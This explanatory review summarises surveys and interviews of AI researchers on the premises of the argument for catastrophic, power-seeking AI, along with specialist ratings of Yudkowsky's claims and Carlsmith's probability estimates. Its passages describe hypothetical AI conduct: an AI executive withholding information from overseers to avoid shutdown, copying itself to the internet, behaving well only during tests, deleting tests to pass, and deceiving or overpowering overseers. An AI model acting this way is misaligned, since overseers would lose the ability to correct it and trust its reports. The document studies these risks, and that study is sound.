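In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about 650 people how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. They chose traits often linked to risk, including whether a system could be trusted to explain its actions accurately. For ten of the traits, the median answer was at least an even chance. The exception was "take actions to attain power", which Grace and colleagues called "arguably the most sinister" because the argument for extinction risk depends on it.

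This looks like a rejection of premise 4, and respondents were in one respect more sceptical than they first appear, because a single advanced system that sought power would have been enough to make the answer yes. Someone might tell a system to acquire as much money and influence as it could, so respondents who considered power-seeking unlikely either discounted that possibility or assumed the question was about systems acting on their own initiative.

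An unlikely event can still account for a 5% risk. Respondents chose from bands of probability, and "even chance" covered 40–60%, so someone who put power-seeking at 20% would have chosen a lower band. If that person also saw a 25% chance that power-seeking systems would cause a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 5%, the median answer to the survey's question about extremely bad outcomes. Respondents also disagreed a great deal, and no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

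Field's respondents appear more willing to accept premise 4, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. The difference may come from the wording. Field set no date, and "sufficiently advanced" allows people to imagine a system far beyond anything they expect by 2043. Field also asked about drives rather than actions, and a system could have some tendency to avoid being switched off without ever doing much about it.

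The loss-of-control argument depends on the claim that AI will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad distinguished this from the claim that AI will seek some power. Neither question covers the claim about permanent loss of control, so the surveys don't measure how many researchers would accept it.

### Will people notice and react in time?

Premise 5 would be less plausible if people could find out why an AI system does what it does. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. They defined this as the system correctly describing its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. Of 912 respondents, 61% said this was unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% said it was likely or very likely.

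The median respondent gave an even chance that people could trust at least some AI systems in 2043 to explain their actions accurately. The difference from the answer about typical systems in 2028 may come partly from the extra fifteen years, but it is also more likely that at least one system will qualify than that a typical one will.

Most respondents therefore expected a condition that would make oversight difficult. This does not mean they expected oversight to fail, because companies can test a system's behaviour or limit its access to other computers without understanding the reasons for its decisions. Respondents could also have been thinking of problems unrelated to loss of control, such as a bank's customers never learning why a system refused them a loan.

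In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people could always turn off AI that behaves badly. Because of the word "always", even someone who expected the off switch to work 99 times out of 100 should disagree with this statement, so the answers are weak evidence of how often respondents expect people to lose control.

An intelligence explosion would also support premise 5. AI Impacts asked 299 respondents how likely it was that the feedback-loop argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

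| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer was "about even", as it was in 2016 and 2022, but more respondents thought the argument was probably wrong (47%) than probably right (29%).

AI Impacts asked two other groups of almost 300 people about the period after high-level machine intelligence arrives. One group estimated the chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The other group estimated the chance of machines vastly better than humans at every profession, and their medians were 10% and 60% over the same periods. Most respondents expected a dramatic acceleration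 at some point but doubted that it would be sudden. That matters for premise 5 because governments could pass laws and build institutions in thirty years that they could not in two.

The argument begins with AI doing nearly all research and development, which was not yet the case in late 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If that trend continues, researchers may soon be able to observe whether the feedback loop exists.

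### Concern without the premises

In Field's survey, which put all nine statements to the same people, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge. At least 26% of respondents (77 minus 51) therefore agreed that researchers should be concerned without agreeing that such drives will emerge. They may have been neutral about the second statement or disagreed with it.

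The 77% and the 43% who called catastrophic risks overstated add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. The two answers can be consistent, because someone could think it a wild exaggeration to say that AI will probably kill everyone and still want researchers to take a 2% risk seriously.

By a similar calculation, at least 19% wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks but thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. This combination is more revealing because it makes most sense if the person has in mind a danger that does not require AGI. At least 12% wanted researchers to be concerned but believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. All of these overlaps could be much larger.

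When Field asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, some respondents described other dangers. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought people were wrong to expect a rogue AI, when the danger came from damage that builds up slowly through fake news, rising inequality and autonomous weapons. Both could think catastrophic risks deserve concern while rejecting premises 2, 3 and 4.

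Field sees two opposing worldviews in the survey data. In the first, AI is a controllable tool: it has no goals of its own, people can turn it off, and the risks are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own, and researchers should be concerned. Respondents who agreed with one statement from a worldview tended to agree with its others. Answers also varied with how soon respondents wanted AGI. On the statement that people can always turn AI off, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

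The pattern is real but weak. Field counted two statements as connected if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, and at 0.25 the answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. Field grouped statements rather than people, so the analysis does not show how many respondents hold either worldview. The 20% or more who favoured concern but also called the risks overstated do not fit clearly into either.

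A puzzling result from Grace and colleagues may also arise because some researchers worry about AI without accepting the premises of the technical arguments. Of the 671 people asked, 55% attributed others' concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings, and only 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". Yet 58% of the whole sample gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 671 were typical of the sample, at least 13% of them did both.

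Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. A researcher who worries about badly specified goals could easily think that people who fear a robot uprising have misunderstood the technology. The question did not specify whose concerns it meant or what they had misunderstood, so the 55% doesn't measure how many researchers reject the argument. Most respondents (56%) also thought they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist.

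In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents gave priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. But 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A respondent could give either answer without holding any particular view about how AI would become dangerous.

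### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field suggests that many sceptics do not know AI safety research well enough to disagree with it. A widely misreported figure has made this look more convincing than it is. Field says in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the share is higher if some of the 63% recognised the name.

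Some respondents accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge and 63% were unfamiliar with the term, so at least 14% must have been in both groups.

Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Of those who knew the term at least fairly well, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group was so small that a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in four.

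The gap was larger for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The seven safety researchers may explain part of this gap. Their average answer of 1.29 is possible only if none of them agreed with the statement, and they probably knew the term. About 26 respondents knew it, and about four of those agreed. Without the safety researchers, that would be four out of 19, or 21%, and a gap as large as the one between 21% and 41% would occur by chance about one time in ten.

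Even a firm correlation would not show that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary than people who think the worry is silly. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on the subject, which is an extreme case of people learning about something because they were already interested in it.

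Field also acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, which could have created some of the correlation. Suppose people answered the survey either because they knew the safety literature or because they had strong objections to it. The respondents unfamiliar with the literature would then mostly be people with strong objections, so they would be unusually sceptical even if unfamiliar researchers in general were not.

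The larger survey does not resolve the question, because two of its tables are hard to reconcile. In one, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of people who had thought about them little. In the other, the median is 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. If 71% of a group gave answers above 10%, the group's median would also be above 10%.

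Field's reading experiment avoids the problem of which came first, because each respondent read a randomly chosen text. One was an excerpt from the Russell essay on which AI Impacts had based its questions. The second came from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns about several new technologies, and the third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

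Respondents were slightly more worried on average after reading the texts, but the change was too small for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. If they were sceptical mainly because they had never seen the argument, a clear statement of it by a leading researcher should have changed some minds.

The experiment was too small and too brief to rule that out. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a fairly large effect. Each text took less than five minutes to read, which is hardly enough time to become familiar with a field of research. Field interprets the result as a sign that people hold stable worldviews and may become defensive when something challenges them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sceptics mainly lack information.

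Some readers had specific objections. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and said the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Another was reminded of the claim that computers will match human intelligence once they have as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Both objected to premise 1, and neither commented on what a very capable system would do if someone built one.

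## Interviews: how researchers answer when the argument is put to them

In an interview, unlike in a survey, researchers can ask what a question means, object, hear a reply and change their minds. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the answers are now a historical record. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations.

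The first email to interviewees did not mention risks from advanced AI, because mentioning them might have biased the sample (Gates 2022). Most interviewees worked at universities, and doctoral students were the largest group. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI, then asked whether and when AI would be able to do every human job, including a chief executive's. The rest of the script built on that example. To introduce the alignment argument, Gates described someone telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers struggle to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates then asked for opinions on the argument that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers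 intended, and that this is dangerous.

Gates also asked about the instrumental incentives argument, which holds that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and that this too is dangerous. Gates illustrated it by continuing the story of the AI executive. Although nobody programmed the executive to value its own survival, it notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, which they give on the basis of a one-page memo, so it leaves out some of the information.

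The alignment question covered premise 3, that training will not reliably give AI the intended goals. The instrumental-incentives question covered only a weak form of premise 4, because a system can have a reason to avoid being switched off without seeking enough power to disempower humanity. Both questions also included the claim of danger, so someone who expected AI to stray from its instructions, but only harmlessly, could reasonably have called the alignment argument invalid.

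### How many accepted each argument

Gates and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the transcripts.

| Answer | Alignment argument | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Answered, but never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| No answer | 2 | 6 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Called it both valid and invalid | At least 18 | At least 15 |

For each argument, most of those who answered called it valid at some point, and most called it invalid at some point. Some may have changed their minds as they talked, and others may have accepted only part of an argument. Gates and Shermohammed counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives 58% for alignment and 60% for instrumental incentives. If people who also called the argument invalid were not counted as accepting it, those figures would be at most 39% and 44%.

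Their breakdowns of the answers imply that between 32 and 38 of the 90 people who gave an answer on both arguments accepted both. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 32 would have. People who accepted one argument were therefore at most moderately more likely to accept the other, which is a good reason to ask about premises 3 and 4 separately.

In the June talk, before the analysis was finished, Gates said that researchers had been much less willing to agree about instrumental incentives than about the earlier questions. The final counts for the two arguments are almost the same, so even the interviewer could not reliably judge the overall result from memory.

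### Reasons for rejecting the arguments

The first five objections in the table are common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument, and the last two are the most common reasons for rejecting the instrumental incentives argument. Most of the replies come from Gates's talk.

| Objection | What it denies | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Normal development will solve the problem | Premise 3, or premise 5 if developers learn from failures | Companies may have no strong commercial reason to match human values closely |
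| Humans are misaligned too | Premise 6, because the harm would be no worse than what people already do | Advanced AI could be more powerful than nearly any person, and its values could be much stranger |
| Testing will catch failures before release | Premise 5 | A system that wants to avoid correction has a reason to behave well during tests |
| Designers will not choose such an objective | Premise 3 | Human values are hard to write down, and they vary between people and over time |
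| Perfect alignment is unnecessary | That small errors in a system's goals lead to power-seeking and catastrophe (premises 4 and 6) | If the system resists correction, people cannot repair the errors that remain |
| Designers will not create an incentive to avoid shutdown | Premise 4 | The incentive follows from almost any goal, since a robot that is switched off cannot fetch coffee |
| People or other AI systems will oversee it | Premise 5 | A system that reasons better than its overseers could deceive them |

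Many of these objections came from researchers who trusted developers to choose sensible objectives, test their systems and supervise them. They could have agreed with Gates about how a badly designed system would behave and still thought that nobody competent would release one.

The replies about testing and imperfect alignment both assume that the system resists correction, so a researcher who rejects premise 4 has no reason to accept them. Gates asked about instrumental incentives last partly because so many people had answered the alignment argument by saying that developers would test the system first.

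The objection about testing is weaker now than it was in 2022, because newer models are more likely to recognise a test.

The belief that normal development will solve the problem is harder to assess, because Gates and Shermohammed used that label for many different answers. Gates found the belief confusing, and doubted that gradual improvement would produce AI that shares all of humanity's values. But a researcher who thinks, like Thorstad, that small errors may be harmless could reply that AI does not need to share all of them. The two sides would then disagree about how large the remaining errors will be and whether people will be able to correct them.

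In reply to the comparison with humans, Gates agreed that people have conflicting values and that a national leader can harm millions. But most people have little power, Gates argued, and they share a biology and much of their culture, which limits how far their values can differ. An AI system would share neither. This reply is less convincing for systems that learn from human writing, since they may also absorb human values from it.

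Some researchers said people could always switch the system off. Gates replied that a system with human-level reasoning might foresee this and copy itself to the internet first. Others suggested not telling the system that people could shut it down, but Gates expected it to work that out through its dealings with the world. Still others said AI would never be conscious. That objection contradicts none of the six premises, and Gates tried to steer people away from the subject.

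Gates was "quite sympathetic" to the objection that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. For example, someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could have made little progress without knowing about deep learning, the method behind modern AI. A researcher can accept the whole argument and still raise this objection, because it is about when to start work. The objection was more persuasive in 2022, when Gates acknowledged that no existing system showed the incentives in question, than in 2026, when researchers were testing whether models resist being shut down.

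Seventeen people brought up misuse as a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 considered advanced AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and several interviewees mentioned it, so nuclear war may have been on their minds more than usual.

### Who accepted the arguments

The clearest pattern was in the answers about premise 1. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said that AGI would exist one day. Of those 73, only 32% gave a date within 50 years, and 40% gave one 50 to 200 years away. Of all 97, 22% thought AGI would never exist. Some of the doubters believed that human biology was special, that machines could not be creative, or that intelligence required a body. The objection about creativity is much harder to defend since the mathematical proofs of 2026.

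Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concluded that expecting AGI was close to a prerequisite for worrying about it. Researchers who expected it were more likely to accept each argument, though the correlations were only 0.28 for alignment and 0.27 for instrumental incentives. Both arguments are about what highly intelligent systems would do if they existed, so doubts about premise 1 should not affect whether someone accepts them. But people who find such systems implausible may not take the rest of the argument seriously.

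Researchers' agreement with the arguments did not vary consistently with when they expected AGI. Those who expected it within 50 years or in more than 200 were more likely to accept the alignment argument than those who expected it in 50 to 200 years. This middle group tended to agree most with the argument about instrumental incentives. The groups were small, and the differences may be due to chance.

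Researchers who had already heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the alignment argument (about 63%, compared with about 53% of those who had not). Of the 55 people who accepted it, 30 had never heard of the field. Many researchers can therefore find the argument plausible the first time they hear it, which slightly supports Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But nearly half of those who had never heard of the field did not accept the argument after it was explained to them.

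Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37. Gates and Shermohammed tested hundreds of correlations without correcting for how many they tested, so one this strong could easily be a coincidence.

### The interviewer's influence

Gates argued back in these conversations. Gates also believed there was "a very good possibility" of dying early because of AGI, and interviewees may have sensed this. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which presents 11 of the conversations, Gates compared the interviews to therapy and wrote that the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, however good the arguments are. Gates thought being friendly, knowing the subject and having a position at Stanford had helped. An interviewee who eventually said "valid" may have been persuaded, or may just have been polite.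 A sceptical interviewer with the same script might have recorded fewer acceptances.

The results are also uncertain because one assistant labelled most of the transcripts, and Gates corrected some labels but did not check them systematically. Gates also skipped some questions to avoid frustrating people. For example, Gates rarely asked researchers who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 people who answered that question, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more or needed a specific problem or incentive first.

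In late July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. The questions asked only for a yes or no, so a lasting effect could have been more worry, more confidence that the worry was mistaken, or more interest in the subject. Among the 47 who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. None of the 12 who did something new at work had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

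### Which versions of the argument researchers liked

Gates and Burns tested written and recorded versions of the arguments in a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 took part. Each participant reviewed about three and a half hours of material and rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined these ratings into one ranking.

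| Rank | Author and title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Different ways of thinking about future AI systems |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | The June 2022 talk about the interviews |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | A short overview for researchers who work on language |
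| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Common misconceptions |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | A short overview of the concern |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Directions for research |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | How trained models could become misaligned |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | A talk version of the argument for existential risk |

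The participants preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers. Several commented that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence. Carlsmith's talk, which makes the fullest case for catastrophe, ranked last in preference. It also tied with Cotra's essay for the lowest agreement, so style was probably not the only problem. Participants could accept much of what Steinhardt wrote about future systems without accepting that AI might end humanity, whereas Carlsmith asked them to consider the whole chain of premises.

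The ranking is only approximate. Participants rated how much they liked each item, and Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 to Gates's 5.4. A reader of the study calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Everyone received the material in the same order, with the authors' names attached. Carlsmith's talk came fairly early, before the more technical explanation of misalignment in Cotra's essay. Gates and Burns did not compare participants' estimates of risk before and after the readings, so a reading that people liked may not have changed their minds.

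*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did measure a change in views, but among people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed objections to it. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the 10 self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, so the result provides almost no evidence about machine-learning researchers.

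### Interviews in 2025 about automating AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. The 25 included seven current and four former researchers at leading AI companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

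Nearly all the participants thought AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, and only two clearly dismissed the idea. But in 16 of the 25 transcripts, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power as a constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be the harder part for AI. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field, so a system would struggle to learn how to choose one.

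These researchers took the possibility more seriously than the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the samples are hardly comparable. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about automated research or self-improving AI, or who had taken part in related workshops, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. AI had also improved a great deal in the two years between the studies.

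The 20 agreed mostly about speed. In 18 transcripts, participants said automated research would make other AI risks worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." People can hold that view whether they fear engineered viruses or misaligned AI. In 17 transcripts, participants worried that AI would advance faster than society could understand or control it, which supports premise 5. Six worried about concentration of power, in which one company or country uses automated research to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. That could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

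Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants suggested that company researchers had watched earlier objections fail as their models improved, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss the subject. One doctoral student said that people who raise it at universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Other participants suspected that believers are more likely to join the companies, or that the companies exaggerate to please investors. If these explanations are right, part of the disagreement comes from where people work and what their colleagues consider respectable, and better arguments might not resolve that part.

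Field and colleagues did not take participants through premises 3 and 4, so their interviews cannot show whether opinions about Gates's two arguments have changed since 2022. Their counts are also rough, because Field developed the categories alone and Anthropic's model Claude sorted people's positions for the charts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly for their own use. But in the results section, Field and colleagues count only 10 of the 20 people who gave a clear answer as expecting companies to keep such systems internal, and list another six as having mixed views.

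## Specialists who scored the arguments one by one

Most of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of the field whose arguments they were judging. Specialists have known these arguments for years, and some have assessed them claim by claim.

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 claims about why AGI is likely to kill everyone. Later that year, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated how far they agreed with each claim. Victoria Krakovna ran the exercise, and the team published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Nine claims drew the most agreement and four the most disagreement.

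| Team's view | Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Human level is nothing special | AI will not stop at human ability, and will learn from less evidence than people need |
| Agreed | Unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | An intelligent enough system with a moderate ability to influence the world could gain overwhelming power |
| Agreed | Capabilities spread beyond the intended tasks | The methods that best solve the problems people want solved also work on problems they would rather AI did not solve |
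| Agreed | Some problems arise only in dangerous settings | Certain failures may first appear when a system can already do enormous harm |
| Agreed | Inner misalignment | Training a system on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective |
| Agreed | No ground truth | No reliable signal can tell the training process whether an output is aligned |
| Agreed | Accepting correction is unnatural | It conflicts with the reasoning of a system that chooses actions for their consequences |
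| Agreed | Large option space | A powerful AI considers options that people cannot foresee |
| Agreed | Human flaws make containment difficult | People can contain only fairly weak systems, because the operators themselves are a weak point |
| Rejected | A "pivotal act" is necessary | Someone must use aligned AI for a large task that stops everyone else from building AI that destroys the world |
| Rejected | Researchers confuse two approaches | They blur the line between AI that acts on humanity's behalf without supervision and AI that accepts correction, and so miss why each is unsolvable |
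| Rejected | Nobody can teach the right mindset | No known training enables people to notice deadly problems for themselves |
| Rejected | There is no plan | A world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now |

The nine accepted claims include weak forms of several premises. The claims about inner misalignment and the lack of a ground truth support premise 3, that training will not reliably give AI the intended goals. The claim about correction supports premise 4, although a system could resist correction without trying to disempower humanity. The claims about dangerous settings, unforeseen options and containment support premise 5, that people will not correct the problem in time. One member thought the claim about human level was "possibly a major source of disagreement" with other machine-learning researchers. That fits Gates's interviews, in which some researchers doubted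 that AGI would ever exist.

The four rejected claims are mostly about strategy. The team agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a small group must do it with one decisive action. One member expected most of the world to oppose building an extremely ambitious AGI, and thought it would be wiser to use advanced AI to improve regulation or alignment methods. Most members also thought people could make progress on the problems even if they hadn't come up with all the arguments themselves.

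Another 16 claims split the team.

| Disputed claim | Comments from team members |
|---|---|
| The world cannot just decide not to build AGI | Worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but Western laboratories might cooperate and gain time |
| A very weak system is not enough | It would not end the danger, or it might do so by helping people cooperate |
| No weak system can perform a pivotal act | True if the act must be a single decisive move, but there may be engineering solutions that need no general-purpose agent |
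| Developers will have to run a system that could kill everyone | People with help from narrow AI might end the danger without one |
| Many problems will not appear naturally at safe levels of ability | Researchers can look for examples in less intelligent systems |
| Fast gains in ability may break several safeguards at once | One member expected very rapid change once AI reached about human level, and another thought fast gains unlikely |
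| Nobody knows how to give a system particular inner properties or verify them | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could solve this |
| Capabilities generalise further than alignment | People can overcome this problem in themselves, so AI might too |
| Intelligence has a simple core but alignment does not | "Help this agent" seems like a fairly simple core |
| No output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | Checking a solution is easier than finding one |
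| Imitating human text is powerful enough only if a different kind of intelligence forms inside the system | Typical safety plans do not depend on imitation |
| AI does not think like people at all | True of highly intelligent AI, or false because AI and people probably form similar concepts |
| Several superintelligent systems would act as one | They may refuse to play the games people intend, but the claim may not hold for structured debates between them |
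| The safety field neglects the deadly problems | It depends on who counts as part of the field |
| Reading the list cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, who must be able to write it | One member had often written the same arguments and did not find the list particularly useful |
| Too few people understand the risks | Anyone who thinks the risk is lower has to disagree |

Members often agreed with a claim as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and in many of these cases they answered "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team concluded that it should have collected one score for the claim and another for its implications.

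Counting only the members' agreement would overestimate how worried they were, because many of their comments qualified it. Yudkowsky had claimed that discovering a medium-strength system was planning to kill people would not enable anyone to build a stronger system that wasn't. Four members mostly agreed, but one added that such a discovery would dramatically change the debate about AI risk, and another hoped to use interpretability during training so that no such system would arise. One member agreed that accepting correction conflicts with reasoning purely about consequences, but doubted that AI tends to reason that way.

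The published ratings also cannot show how many members accepted the whole argument. The team sorted the answers to each claim from agree to disagree, so readers can't match one member's answers across claims. Some members rated Yudkowsky's original wording, and others rated one- or two-sentence summaries.

In a later comment, Krakovna wrote that the pattern probably still held, or might have shifted somewhat towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey. She had become more optimistic about global cooperation. She found the best language models "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability", meaning they did little of the relentless goal-seeking that worried Yudkowsky. She also thought their ability to deceive lagged behind their usefulness for alignment research. That impression is now old, and models have since become better at distinguishing tests from real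 use. Krakovna had hoped other groups would run the survey, ideally with the two scores, but as far as she could tell none had.

### The same list in 2026

Readers discussed Yudkowsky's claims again in April 2026 in response to a blog post, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which argued that alignment methods do not have to work across a huge leap in ability, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4, as long as developers can handle each smaller step between models. A commenter compared this to stopping a very intelligent thief with one simple trick after another while making the thief more intelligent.

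Two other commenters discussed whether training can give a system goals about the world itself and not only about the signals it receives. A programming model might aim to produce working software, or it might aim only to pass the tests, in which case it could delete them. One commenter argued that no known method reliably produces goals about the world. The other pointed out that newer models delete tests less often, so developers must have some influence. Both agreed that nobody knows what goals current models have or can reliably choose them. They therefore accepted a weak form of premise 3 but disagreed about how serious an obstacle it is, much as the DeepMind team had.

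### Carlsmith's probabilities and his reviewers'

Asking for probabilities reduces this ambiguity, because someone who accepts that alignment is difficult must also estimate how likely that difficulty is to lead to disaster. Carlsmith estimated the chance that each of his six claims would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

| Short name | Claim | Estimate | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
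| Feasibility | People can build and afford AI that is highly capable, plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by expert opinion |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Many tasks seem to need planning, but collections of specialised systems might do them instead |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in practice are much harder to build than ones that would but look attractive to use | 40% | Developers cannot directly control what goals training produces, but testing should reveal many problems |
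| Damage | Unintended power-seeking does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, though earlier failures should serve as warnings |
| Disempowerment | It grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| Catastrophe | This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very likely, though he had not thought about it much |

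Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. He considered this figure so unstable that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Plausible low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that did not fit all six premises.

To explain why people might use a system they did not trust, Carlsmith imagined that scientists had bred chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for their users in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. Carlsmith thought the pressure to use them would be hard to resist during a pandemic, and that anyone who refused would fall behind competitors who used them.

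Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the same probabilities. Twelve let Carlsmith publish their answers, although some did not estimate every probability. All the figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | 95 | over 77 |
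| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
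| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
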